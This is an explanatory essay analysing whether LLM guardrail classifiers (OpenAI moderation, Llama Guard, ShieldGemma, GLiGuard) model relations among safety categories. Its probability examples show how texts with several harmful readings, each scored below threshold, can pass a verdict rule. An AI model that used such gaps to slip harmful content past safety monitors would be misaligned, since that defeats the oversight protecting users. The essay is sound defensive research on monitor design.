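# Whether guardrail classifiers for language models capture interactions among safety categories

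## What guardrail classifiers do and what "interaction" between categories means

A guardrail classifier, or guardrail, is a separate model that reads the text going into or coming out of a language model and judges whether that text is unsafe. Most guardrails work from a list of safety categories, which are named kinds of harm such as self-harm, violence or hate. The full list, with any subcategories, is the guardrail's taxonomy. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2025) argues that existing guardrails treat these categories as unrelated and are worse for it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "related" means, and it can mean at least three things.

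A developer can use a guardrail to check the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer, or both. *GSPR* (2025), a paper on guardrails that reason from written policies, defines the input as either the prompt alone or the prompt together with the answer. Checking the prompt can stop a request before the chatbot writes anything, while checking the answer can catch a harmful reply to an innocent-looking question. OpenAI offers developers both checks in a single call, which returns separate scores for the prompt and the answer. The chatbot still writes its answer, and the developer's software has to check the scores before showing it to anyone. If the answer streams to the screen word by word, the scores arrive only once it is complete, too late to withhold it.

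### From text to verdict

In *False positive*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Hawkes describes sending OpenAI's moderation model a student's question about solving equations: "Is elimination the easiest method here?"

The model reads the sentence and returns thirteen category scores, one for each category in its taxonomy. A category score is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the model's confidence that the text falls under that category. The system then compares scores with thresholds, which turns each score into a yes or a no. For the algebra question, self-harm and violence both came back as yes. Last comes the verdict, the overall decision that the text is safe or unsafe. According to OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page, the verdict is positive whenever any category is. With s_k for the score in category k and t_k for the threshold there, the rule is:

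verdict = unsafe if s_k ≥ t_k for at least one category k, otherwise safe

So the student's question counted as unsafe twice. Hawkes then added the earlier conversation about mathematics to the input, leaving the question unchanged, and reported that the result improved.

The thresholds need not be 0.5. In another forum thread, *Dealing with Moderation API False Positives*, a user complains that a request to answer in the style of *The Simpsons* was flagged with a violence score of only 35%. The developer decides what happens after a flag. OpenAI recommends treating the scores as signals for the developer's own policy, not as an automatic block.

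Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, first writes "safe" or "unsafe" as text and then lists the violated categories, so it does not compute the verdict from them. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains that the model's score for "unsafe" is the probability of the first token (roughly, the first word) it generates. Another guardrail, Qwen3Guard, also has a "controversial" grade between safe and unsafe, according to *Bielik Guard* (2026).

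### A taxonomy, and the people who apply it

OpenAI's thirteen categories consist of six broad ones and seven subcategories. Harassment and hate each have a "threatening" subcategory, illicit advice has "violent", sexual content has "minors" and violence has "graphic". Self-harm has two:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| self-harm | Text that promotes, encourages or depicts acts such as suicide, cutting or eating disorders |
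| self-harm/intent | The speaker says that they are doing such a thing or mean to |
| self-harm/instructions | Text that encourages such acts, or gives instructions or advice on how to carry them out |

To turn a list like this into training data, people have to read texts and mark which categories apply. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for an earlier version of the model. The team wrote detailed definitions and tried to make the categories as mutually exclusive as possible, so that annotators would have fewer doubtful cases. It held regular calibration sessions on texts where the outside annotators and OpenAI's own auditors disagreed, then rewrote the instructions with more examples. For each category, the auditors also rechecked ten texts that annotators had marked as harmful and ten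 that the model scored above 50%.

The categories still overlapped. In one set of texts that the team chose to be rich in harmful material, about 40% had at least one label. The shares for the five broad categories add up to nearly 47%, so some texts must have had more than one.

Harmful text is also very rare in ordinary use. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. At those rates, ten thousand random prompts would contain about four examples of self-harm and one or two hateful threats. This rarity makes guardrails harder to train and makes some obvious ways of measuring them useless.

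### How researchers measure a guardrail

Suppose a guardrail reads 1,000 texts, of which 50 are unsafe. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe texts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Safe texts | 20 | 930 | 950 |

The detection rate, also known as recall, is the share of unsafe texts that the guardrail flags: 40 / 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it wrongly flags: 20 / 950, or 2.1%. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe, which here is 40 / 60, or 67%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

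F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, would be 97%, only slightly higher than the 95% a guardrail would score by flagging nothing. Markov and colleagues dropped accuracy from their audits for this reason and used F1.

When harmful prompts are rare, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections even if the false positive rate is low. At the self-harm frequency in OpenAI's traffic, 100,000 prompts would contain about 40 cases. A guardrail with the rates above would catch 32 of them and raise about 2,100 false alarms. A detection rate also means little on its own, because a guardrail that flags every prompt detects 100% of the harmful ones.

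Unlike F1, the detection rate and the false positive rate, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) does not depend on the choice of a single threshold. To compute it, one lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall at each step and measures the area under the curve. A guardrail gets 1 if it ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. If it ranks texts at random, it gets roughly the share of unsafe texts in the test set, which is 0.05 in the example. AUPRC values from test sets with different shares of unsafe text are therefore not directly comparable.

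OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports that its current model has an AUPRC of 0.841 for self-harm, 0.826 for self-harm/intent and 0.673 for self-harm/instructions. The lower score for instructions looks like a weakness in a narrow category, though part of the drop may reflect how few such texts the test set held. The figures date from the model's release in September 2024, and OpenAI has not extended them to newer datasets.

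### What Kang and Li claim

Kang and Li write in their abstract that existing guardrails, with OpenAI's model and Llama Guard as the examples, treat safety categories independently and "fail to explicitly capture the intercorrelations among them". They say that three limitations have resulted:

1. Guardrails are less effective because they have had too little training on rare categories that correlate with others.
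2. Guardrails are susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts altered so that a harmful request passes a model's safeguards.
3. Guardrails are inflexible when someone adds a new category.

Their remedy, R²-Guard, adds written logical rules on top of the category scores of other guardrails.

Kang and Li's introduction is more careful than their abstract. It says that the usual way of training guardrails "potentially overlooks" the relations among categories, and that this "can lead to" the first two limitations. It also gives different causes, attributing the jailbreak problem to a lack of explicit safety knowledge and the inflexibility to the need for retraining. Neither is the same as treating categories independently, so proving that guardrails ignore every relation among their categories would not by itself explain why jailbreaks work.

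The meaning of the complaint also depends on the word "explicitly". Kang and Li accept that a trained guardrail encodes safety knowledge implicitly in its parameters. The complaint could mean only that nobody wrote the relations down as rules, which is true of most guardrails and not very interesting. The more interesting possibility is that the guardrails have failed to learn the relations from their training data, which experiments would have to establish.

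Labelling categories independently means deciding each one without using the decisions on the others, which the technical literature calls binary relevance. A guardrail that works this way can still produce scores that rise and fall together, because every score comes from the same text.

Later work partly supports the third limitation. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) also says that guardrails trained on fixed categories need retraining or relabelling for new ones, though it presents a model meant to handle unseen categories without either. *Opir* (2026) says that guardrails built on language models need either new training or a rewritten prompt to adopt a new taxonomy. Rewriting a prompt can be fiddly, but it is much less work than retraining a model.

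### Three meanings of "interaction"

Label dependence means that knowing one category label changes the probability of another. This can happen even when neither category's definition mentions the other, just as people who buy a tent often buy a sleeping bag as well. Texts that threaten a person, for example, will often count as both harassment and violence. Overlap alone does not establish dependence, since unrelated labels also land on the same text now and then. In the OpenAI sample where 40% of texts carried a label, five unrelated labels with the same frequencies would also have covered about 40% of the texts between them. Determining whether the labels are dependent would therefore require the counts for each pair of categories, not just that total.

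A logical relation is stricter because it follows from what the words mean. Every poodle is a dog, and nobody is both a teenager and seventy years old. In OpenAI's taxonomy, sexual content involving minors is by definition sexual content, so the narrow label should never appear without the broad one. In the sample response on OpenAI's *Create moderation* page, every subcategory scores below its broad category. For example, violence scores above 0.999 and graphic violence scores 0.843. This is what one would expect from a model that had learned the nesting, though one sample from a manual is weak evidence.

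The self-harm categories don't relate to each other as neatly as their names suggest. A bare statement that someone plans to hurt themselves belongs under self-harm/intent, but it is arguable whether it "promotes, encourages, or depicts" anything, as the broad category requires. Intent and instructions can also overlap, since a person can announce a plan and describe the method in the same message. Anyone writing down the logical relations in a taxonomy therefore has to make choices that the definitions leave open.

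Joint harm arises when a combination is harmful although each element would be acceptable alone, as when bleach and ammonia, both ordinary cleaning products, are mixed and produce a toxic gas. Markov and colleagues encountered this problem in detecting hate speech. An earlier version of their model gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate, apparently because of the words alone. The team built sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket, so that the same negative word appeared in hateful and harmless sentences. After they added 69,000 of these synthetic examples, average AUPRC for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. They believe the contrast taught the model to look for the negative word and the group together. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it, and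 adding 60,000 labelled samples from real traffic later raised average AUPRC to 0.843.

The elements in this example are words, and the harm falls entirely within one category, so a rule connecting hate to violence or harassment would not help find it. A guardrail can therefore capture one kind of interaction and miss another. A model might respect the logical relations by giving every subcategory a lower score than its broad category, yet fail to flag a hateful sentence made of inoffensive words. A guardrail trained only to label text "safe" or "unsafe" might flag that sentence even though it has no categories to relate. Kang and Li's term "intercorrelations" suggests label dependence, while their examples, self-harm and its subcategories, suggest logical relations. Evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to the other, and is even less likely to apply to joint harm.

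An interaction between categories can affect the category labels without affecting the overall verdict. For example, a guardrail might score a text that explains how to self-harm 0.9 for self-harm/instructions but only 0.3 for self-harm, with both thresholds at 0.5. The category labels contradict each other, but under OpenAI's rule the verdict is still unsafe, which is correct, and fixing the contradiction would not change it. Using a relation between categories changes this kind of verdict only when it moves the whole text from safe to unsafe or the reverse, for instance when several scores are just below their thresholds. Kang and Li mostly test verdicts, by measuring how well guardrails distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones. A developer who sends self-harm messages to a trained human reviewer and fraud attempts to someone else also needs correct category labels.

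## When relations between labels change the verdict: the probability theory

Suppose someone writes "By tonight this will all be over", and there is a 30% chance that they are planning suicide, a 30% chance that they are threatening somebody else and a 40% chance that they have a thesis to hand in. An accurate guardrail would score the message 0.3 for self-harm and 0.3 for violence. With both thresholds at 0.5, OpenAI's rule labels it safe. But the two harmful readings exclude each other, so their probabilities add up to 0.6, and the message is more likely unsafe than safe.

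"Tonight I'm taking us both out" could get the same two scores for a different reason. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it announces a murder-suicide and a 70% chance that it refers to dinner plans. Self-harm and violence then apply together or not at all, so the probability that the message is unsafe is only 0.30. A third message might contain two unrelated, ambiguous remarks, one about the writer's own life and one about a neighbour, each with a 30% chance of being harmful. That message is safe only if both remarks are harmless, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the probability that it is unsafe is 0.51.

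| How the two categories relate | Both apply | At least one applies | Verdict at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contains the other and they always occur together | 0.30 | 0.30 | safe |
| Independent | 0.09 | 0.51 | unsafe |
| Mutually exclusive | 0 | 0.60 | unsafe |

For two categories A and B, the formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The scores supply the first two terms on the right, but the last one depends on how the categories relate. If nothing is known about that, the probability still has limits, and they hold for any number of categories:

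largest score ≤ P(at least one category applies) ≤ sum of the scores (at most 1)

The lower limit holds because the probability that at least one category applies can't be lower than the probability of the most likely category. The upper limit holds because adding the scores counts every overlap more than once, so the sum is never lower than the probability that at least one category applies.

A relation between categories can therefore change the verdict only if the largest score is below the threshold and the sum reaches it. A text that scores 0.9 for violence is unsafe whatever its other scores are, and a text whose only scores are 0.1 and 0.2 is safe however the two categories are related. The range of possible probabilities tends to be wider when a taxonomy has more categories. If each of thirteen categories scores 0.05, the probability that the text is unsafe could be anything from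 0.05 to 0.65, and it would be 0.49 if the categories were independent.

When all thresholds are equal, OpenAI's rule amounts to comparing the largest score with the threshold. The largest score is the lower limit on the probability that at least one category applies, and the probability equals that limit when the categories overlap completely. A guardrail that scores its categories separately and then applies this rule therefore behaves as if they overlapped completely, not as if they were independent.

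For nested categories, complete overlap is the right assumption. If self-harm/instructions lies inside self-harm, the probability that either applies is the probability of self-harm. The relation between the two therefore cannot change the verdict when the scores are accurate, although Kang and Li use this pair to illustrate what guardrails overlook. The rule fails on texts like the first message, which has several alternative harmful readings, none of which reaches the threshold.

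### Before and after reading the text

Labels A and B are marginally dependent if P(B | A) ≠ P(B) across a whole dataset, and conditionally dependent if P(B | A, x) ≠ P(B | x) once the text x is known. *Learning Interpretable Rules for Multi-label Classification* (2018) describes marginal dependence as global, arising for example from a label hierarchy, and conditional dependence as local to a single input.

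*On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification* (Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues, 2012) shows with constructed examples that neither kind of dependence implies the other. In one example, two labels follow the same function of the input, each with its own random noise. They are correlated across the dataset, and almost identical if there is little noise, but once the input is known, one label gives no further information about the other. In another example, the input is a single digit, 0 or 1. The two labels always agree when it is 0 and always differ when it is 1. Across the dataset these opposite relationships cancel out, leaving no correlation, but anyone who knows the input can work out one label from the other.

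A classifier that reads texts well doesn't need to infer one label from another. If a message contains a plain threat, the classifier can detect the violence from the words, and knowing that the message is also harassment adds nothing. Similarly, a shop assistant who hears that a customer bought a tent can guess that they also bought a sleeping bag, but has no use for the guess if the customer's trolley is in view.

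*Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data* (2025) calls it a "common misconception" that dependent labels require a joint model. Labels will be dependent because they are all functions of the same input, so the relevant test is whether they stay dependent once the input is known. If safety categories often occur together in a dataset, that does not prove that a guardrail is missing interactions between them.

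Labels can be conditionally dependent only if the text leaves some doubt about them. In labelled data, some of that doubt comes from the annotators. An annotator who doesn't realise that "taking us both out" might refer to dinner will mark both self-harm and violence, so the two mistakes occur together. Dembczyński and colleagues split each label into a part that the input determines and an error term, and prove that labels are conditionally dependent exactly when their error terms are. Logical relations between labels hold for every text, even one that leaves no doubt, but they may not change the verdict, as the self-harm pair shows.

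When training data is scarce, modelling the links between labels can help even if the labels are conditionally independent. *Classifier Chain Networks for Multi-Label Classification* (Touw and van de Velden, 2024) therefore goes too far in stating that it can help only if they are conditionally dependent. In one of Dembczyński and colleagues' experiments, the labels were conditionally independent and the classifiers had only 50 training examples. Stacking, in which a second round of classifiers corrects each label using the first round's predictions for all of them, still made fewer errors than separate classifiers. The gain was largest when all the labels followed the same function of the input. The labels then amount to repeated noisy measurements of one thing, and pooling them makes up for some of the missing examples.

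### What counts as a correct answer

Suppose the odds for the first message change slightly, to 40% suicide, 30% a threat to somebody else, and 30% a thesis. A guardrail that has to name the categories can give four answers.

| Answer | Chance that the whole set is right | Expected number of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.30 | 0.7 |
| self-harm only | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| violence only | 0.30 | 1.1 |
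| both | 0 | 1.3 |

"Neither" is the best answer under the Hamming loss, which is the share of yes-or-no decisions that are wrong. "Self-harm only" is the best answer under the subset 0/1 loss, which counts the whole set as wrong if any label is wrong. Separate classifiers can produce the first answer, because their scores of 0.4 and 0.3 are both below 0.5, but those two scores aren't enough to identify the second. If the categories had been independent with the same scores, "neither" would have been the most likely set, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

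Dembczyński and colleagues prove in general that knowing the probability of each label given the input is enough to minimise the Hamming loss, so separate labelling can be optimal. To minimise the subset 0/1 loss, a classifier needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of labels, or at least enough of it to identify the most likely combination. The same answer minimises both losses if the labels are conditionally independent given the input, or if one combination has a probability of at least 0.5. When the best answers differ, the one that minimises the Hamming loss can have a probability of getting every label right that is almost 0.5 lower than that of the most likely combination.

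The proofs assume that the classifier can represent any function and has access to the true probabilities. Under that assumption, labelling each category separately is also good enough for any measure that researchers calculate one category at a time, such as OpenAI's AUPRC for self-harm.

The verdict differs from both of these targets because it depends on the probability that no category applies, a single number from the joint distribution. With the original odds for the thesis message, "neither" is the best answer label by label and also the most likely whole set, at 0.40, but the message has a 0.60 probability of being unsafe. A guardrail that derived its verdict from its labels could therefore be optimal on both measures that Dembczyński and colleagues analysed and still return the wrong verdict.

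### Classifier chains

One popular way to model dependence is the classifier chain, which Read, Pfahringer and colleagues (2019), in *Classifier Chains*, review. It takes the separate classifiers of independent labelling and connects them:

1. The developer puts the categories in some order, for example self-harm, violence, hate.
2. The first classifier learns to predict self-harm from the text alone.
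3. The second learns to predict violence from the text and the true self-harm label, and the third learns to predict hate from the text and both earlier labels.
4. On a new text the true labels are unknown, so each classifier receives the predictions of the earlier ones in their place.

The chain follows the product rule of probability:

P(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

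In principle, this can express any relation among the labels. But finding the most likely combination takes a lot of computation, because thirteen categories have 8,192 combinations. The original method avoids the search by choosing yes or no at each step, similar to how a guardrail lists the violated categories one by one.

This shortcut would misclassify the thesis message. Self-harm has a probability of 0.3, so the chain outputs no. Given that answer, violence has a probability of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43, so the chain outputs no again. If the chain kept the probabilities instead, the chance of two no answers would be 0.7 × 0.57 = 0.40, which gives the correct probability of 0.60 for "unsafe". The verdict requires only the path where every answer is no, however many categories there are.

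Chains can also pass on their mistakes. Each classifier trains on true labels but runs on predicted ones, which may be wrong (Senge, del Coz and Hüllermeier, 2019, *Rectifying Classifier Chains for Multi-Label Classification*). If every classifier errs independently with probability ε, the classifier in position j receives entirely correct labels with probability (1 − ε)^(j−1). With an error rate of 5%, the thirteenth classifier would get entirely correct labels only 54% of the time. Senge and colleagues think the real figure is lower, because wrong inputs make further errors more likely.

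They tested this by training chains in 500 random orders on three standard datasets and comparing the chain's prediction at each position with that of a separate classifier for the same label. On two datasets the chain was worse from the start and fell further behind at later positions. On the third it was better at first and then fell behind. In simulations with strongly dependent labels, chains beat separate classifiers only up to about 15 labels. With weaker dependence, they were already worse at five labels. Strong dependence makes a chain rely more on the earlier labels, which helps if those labels are right but does harm otherwise.

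The product rule holds for every order of the labels, so the order makes no difference in theory, but according to *Tree-Based Dynamic Classifier Chains* (Loza Mencía, Kulessa and colleagues, 2021), it makes a substantial difference in practice. Loza Mencía and colleagues suggest that in a daytime photograph it is easier to spot the car first and infer the headlamps, while at night it is easier to spot the headlamps first and infer the car. No fixed order suits both photographs. Thirteen categories have more than six billion possible orders, too many to try. Loza Mencía and colleagues chose the order separately for each input, starting with the most certain label, and found that this worked better than a fixed order in otherwise identical models. Another common solution is to train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions by voting.

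Touw and van de Velden pass probabilities along the chain instead of yes-or-no decisions and train all the classifiers together. In their model, a number for each pair of labels determines how strongly the earlier label affects the later one. When all these numbers are zero, the model predicts each label independently of the others. A chain with enough training data could therefore learn to set them to zero.

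### Where the gains may come from

Many studies report that classifier chains and similar methods outperform separate classifiers. Read and Hollmén (2015), in *Multi-label Classification using Labels as Hidden Nodes*, doubt that modelling dependence explains the improvement. They imagine two people sorting photographs, one marking beaches and the other marking urban scenes. If the first person got better at recognising beaches by looking at the second person's decisions, we would suspect that the first person wasn't very good at the task.

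Their main demonstration is a toy problem with three labels. The input is two binary digits, and the labels record whether at least one digit is 1 (OR), whether both are (AND) and whether exactly one is (XOR). Logistic regression, which separates yes from no with a straight line, can learn OR and AND but not XOR. Separate logistic classifiers got 83% of the individual labels right, and got all three labels right 47% of the time. A chain in a suitable order got every label right, because XOR means "OR but not AND" and the XOR classifier could use the earlier predictions. In an unsuitable order, the chain did no better than the separate classifiers.

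The input determines all three labels completely, so there is no conditional dependence for the chain to model. The chain worked because it used the OR and AND predictions as extra features. Separate logistic classifiers also got everything right when Read and Hollmén first passed the input through random curved functions. The hidden layers of a neural network provide extra features in the same way, and if those features are rich enough, the network can predict each label from them separately, with no links between the outputs.

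Read and Hollmén compared nine methods on eleven datasets, including the toy problem. Separate classifiers built from random forests, which can learn curved boundaries, had the best average rank (1.32, where 1 is first place) when errors were counted label by label. When whole label sets were scored, they ranked fifth on average, and the best method was one of Read and Hollmén's own, which adds artificial labels as extra features. These results fit the theory. They also mean that better base classifiers did not provide every benefit of the more elaborate methods.

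Read and Hollmén add that progress on the standard datasets has levelled off and that the leading methods seldom beat one another by a significant margin. Dembczyński and colleagues had found a similar problem on a dataset of landscape photographs. Treating each combination of labels as its own class outperformed separate linear classifiers, even when each label was scored separately, but separate classifiers that could learn curved boundaries did better still. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) argues more generally that a joint model may win on the Hamming loss, which requires no joint modelling, for reasons other than dependence between labels.

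Weak scores can make a relation look more useful than the limits at the start of this section allow. Suppose 5% of texts contain a certain harm, and two detectors that rely on different clues each give a text a score of 0.3. Each clue raised the odds of harm about eightfold, from 1:19 to 3:7. If the clues are independent among harmful texts and also among harmless ones, together they raise the odds about 66-fold, to a probability of 0.78. This exceeds the upper limit of 0.60 because each detector used only part of the evidence, so neither score was the probability given the whole text. A single guardrail's scores come from one model reading one text, so their evidence probably overlaps a great deal, which would make the gain smaller.

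Guardrails built on language models have many hidden layers that all categories share, so Read and Hollmén's argument should apply fairly strongly to them. But these experiments all used much simpler classifiers, mostly on a few hundred to a few thousand examples, so none tested the argument on such a guardrail. The mathematics still holds for the guardrails of 2025 and 2026, but for them the claim that shared features make links between categories unnecessary is only a well-founded expectation.

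### Learning the verdict directly

The strongest theoretical reply to Kang and Li is that a guardrail can reach a verdict without using categories. A developer can train a model on texts that annotators have labelled simply "safe" or "unsafe". If annotators labelled 60% of the training texts resembling the thesis message "unsafe", the model can learn to output about 0.6. It has no scores for self-harm and violence to combine, so it doesn't need to estimate how they overlap. Because "unsafe" is a single label, the best decision depends only on its probability given the text. A guardrail that represented no relations among categories could therefore still give verdicts as good as the text allows.

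This reply assumes plenty of training data, but some harms, such as self-harm, are very rare in ordinary use. A model that sees only a handful of these cases, labelled only "unsafe", may not learn what they have in common. Category labels carry more information per example, and a link to a more common category could make up for some of the missing cases, as stacking did with 50 training examples. Kang and Li's first complaint, about too little training on rare categories, is strongest for these harms.

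The reply also fails when developers switch categories on and off. Suppose a writing tool for crime novelists permits violence but must catch signs of suicide. With violence switched off, the thesis message should drop from 0.60 to 0.30, while the dinner message should stay at 0.30 because a murder-suicide is still self-harm. Nobody can calculate either result from the original verdict alone. Thirteen categories allow 8,191 policies with at least one category switched on, too many to train a separate model for each. A guardrail that reads the policy together with the text could learn to give the right verdict directly if its training included enough different policies.

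Many systems, including OpenAI's, derive their verdicts from category scores. The thesis message and the dinner message both score 0.3 for self-harm and 0.3 for violence, yet only the first is more likely unsafe than safe. Lowering the thresholds to 0.25 would flag both. A written rule that self-harm and violence exclude each other would be right for the first message but wrong for the second. R²-Guard's rules have the same weights for every text, so it could distinguish the two messages only if another input score differed, such as its separate score for "unsafe".

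## How existing guardrails assign categories, and what their training data records

Kang and Li give OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard as examples of guardrails that treat categories independently. OpenAI's published design produces all the category scores at once, so no score can depend on another. Llama Guard writes its categories one after another, so an earlier category can influence a later one. By design alone, only OpenAI's model treats categories independently. The training data complicates this distinction, because Llama Guard apparently learned from texts with only one category each.

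### Separate scores from shared features

Markov and colleagues describe a small language model with eight "heads" in place of its final layer, one for each of the five broad categories and three severe subcategories that the model covered in 2022. Each head is a small network that turns the language model's features, its internal description of a text, into one score. The heads share the same features, and training on all eight categories shapes them. Examples of threats labelled "violence" could therefore also help the model recognise harassment, although the harassment head never receives the violence score.

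OpenAI chose this separation deliberately. Markov and colleagues compared it with a single deeper network that had eight outputs, and found that separate heads were better at "avoiding interference between categories" and needed fewer parameters. They published no figures for this comparison. Still, it complicates Kang and Li's view that guardrails lack links between categories, because OpenAI's developers wanted to avoid some of those links.

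Shared features can also cause the same mistake in several categories. When OpenAI's staff tried to make the model fail before release, they found that words such as "black" could raise the scores for hate and violence together, even in a sentence about cats. Two scores that rise together may come from the same mistake, so agreement between categories is not always good evidence that a text is harmful.

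This design is independent labelling in the strict sense, and its scores don't show how two uncertain categories relate. According to *Advancing Content Moderation* (2024), the current model accepts images as well as text. It still returns one score per category, as separate heads would, but other designs could do the same.

### Verdict first, categories second

Llama Guard receives its taxonomy in its input, as a numbered list of categories with definitions, followed by the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but for the answer Llama Guard outputs "unsafe" and, on the next line, the code for Criminal Planning.

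Llama Guard gives its verdict after reading every category definition but before writing any category labels, so the labels cannot affect the verdict. It therefore learns the verdict directly, which largely avoids the problem of deriving one from separate scores. Kang and Li's criticism applies better to the second line, where the model lists the categories. Even there, the model predicts each category from text that includes the categories it has already written, much as in a classifier chain.

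That link is useful for applying one of the definitions, because Criminal Planning covers only texts that fit none of the other categories. If the chatbot had advised shooting the zookeeper to get at the tiger, Llama Guard should not add Criminal Planning after writing the code for Violence & Hate. The code it has just written is part of the input it uses to predict what comes next.

The training data gave it little practice. Members of Meta's in-house red team (people who look for ways to make a model misbehave) assigned one category to each prompt and one to each response. The published counts confirm this:

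| Category | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 7,228 | 6,550 |
| Criminal Planning | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| Violence & Hate | 1,750 | 1,909 |
| Regulated or Controlled Substances | 566 | 581 |
| Sexual Content | 283 | 347 |
| Guns & Illegal Weapons | 166 | 222 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 89 | 96 |
| Total | 13,997 | 13,997 |

The dataset has 13,997 prompts and 13,997 responses, so no text counts towards two categories. If the training answers followed these labels, every list of categories in Llama Guard's training data had one item, and the model was never trained to predict a second category given the first. Criminal Planning, the catch-all category, accounts for 58% of the unsafe prompts.

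The self-harm figure supports Kang and Li's point about rare categories. Meta used three quarters of the data for training, including about 67 self-harm prompts. Yet in Meta's test, Llama Guard detected self-harm prompts better than sexual ones, despite having about a third as many training examples. The test included only about 22 self-harm prompts, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that detection depends on more than the number of examples.

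A further step in the training may have taught Llama Guard to treat categories separately. Developers want to be able to remove a category from the list, so Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a text violated and changed the correct answer to "safe". If a request for help buying an illegal gun is labelled only Guns & Illegal Weapons, for example, deleting that category changes the answer to "safe", even though the request then fits Criminal Planning, which covers crimes that no other category covers. Examples like this would teach the model not to apply a related category in place of the deleted one, which is useful if the developer wants to permit the text and harmful otherwise.

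Inan and colleagues measured performance on a single category by running the model with only that category in the list, so the labels and definitions of other categories could not influence the decision. Whether the same guardrail can use links among its categories therefore depends on how a developer uses it.

These counts describe the original Llama Guard. Later versions have larger taxonomies. Llama Guard 4, the newest version in the comparisons below, has 12 billion parameters, and its training data may differ.

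### One question at a time, or no categories at all

*ShieldGemma* (2024) introduces Google's text guardrail, which covers sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The model outputs a single "yes" or "no", so a developer who wants to know which of the four harms is present has to run it separately for each one. The result for harassment is not available when the model checks for hate speech. Of the designs discussed here, this comes closest to what Kang and Li describe. However, the same network checks for all four harms, so training on one can still change how it handles another.

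The guardrail in *WildGuard* (2024) predicts whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. It does not output safety categories, so the question of whether it labels them independently does not apply. It may have learned that threats and harassment tend to occur together, or that two harmless words are hateful in combination, but such patterns can appear only in those three predictions.

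### GLiGuard: labels that attend to one another

GLiGuard, from May 2026, sits between these designs. Most current guardrails are language models that write their answers word by word. GLiGuard is an encoder, a network that reads its whole input at once and classifies it without writing anything. It has 0.3 billion parameters, while the guardrails its developers compared it with have between 7 and 27 billion. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, describe how it reaches a decision:

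1. The software puts the possible labels and the text into one sequence. The labels include safe and unsafe, 14 kinds of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, with a special marker in front of each label.
2. The encoder processes the sequence with attention, a mechanism that lets each position draw on information from every other position. The marker for harassment can therefore take in the text, but also the marker for violence.
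3. The same small scoring network turns each marker's final state into a number. It handles each marker on its own.
4. For the harm categories, a sigmoid function squeezes each number into a probability between 0 and 1. Categories with a probability of at least 0.5 become labels.

In step 2, early layers of the encoder could detect that a text is probably violent, and later layers could use that information to help determine the harassment score. After step 2, the categories are separate, so the harassment score doesn't change when the violence score crosses its threshold.

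Training also treats each harm category separately. With p_i for the predicted probability of category i, and y_i equal to 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise, the penalty for one text is:

loss = −Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)]

The loss sums one term per category and has no term for any pair, so its average does not depend on whether two uncertain categories occur together or exclude each other. GLiGuard could use relations among categories to improve its individual scores, but the loss does not reward it for predicting combinations correctly.

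GLiGuard's design lets its category markers attend to one another, but the encoder might make almost no use of this and classify every category from the text. Training somewhat discourages reliance on other markers, because the developers shuffled the labels and left out each candidate label 15% of the time. A model that relied heavily on the violence marker to detect harassment would do badly whenever that marker was missing. One could test whether attention between the markers affects GLiGuard's results by blocking it, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. For Llama Guard, one could insert a false first category into its answer and see whether the second changes.

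### GLiGuard's rules for the verdict

GLiGuard has a separate safe-or-unsafe label, whose two options compete for a total probability of 1. Zaratiana and colleagues then let other labels override it. A harm category other than "benign" can change the verdict from safe to unsafe, and so can a jailbreak strategy. For responses, a detected refusal makes the verdict safe. They tested four combinations on five sets of prompts. The figures are F1 scores in percent:

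| What can make a prompt "unsafe" | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | OpenAI | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety label only | 93.4 | 95.8 | 73.0 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Safety or harm | 97.7 | 99.0 | 69.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak | 95.6 | 98.5 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 98.7 | 99.3 | 66.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

The team kept the second combination because it had the best average. The gain comes entirely from SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which contain a high proportion of clearly harmful or adversarial prompts. A rule that can only add flags will usually do well on such tests. On the other three benchmarks, the average falls from 82.0 to 80.6. For responses, adding the harm categories left the average unchanged at 82.7. The team also chose the rule using the same benchmarks as its main results, so the 0.7-point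 gain is probably slightly overstated.

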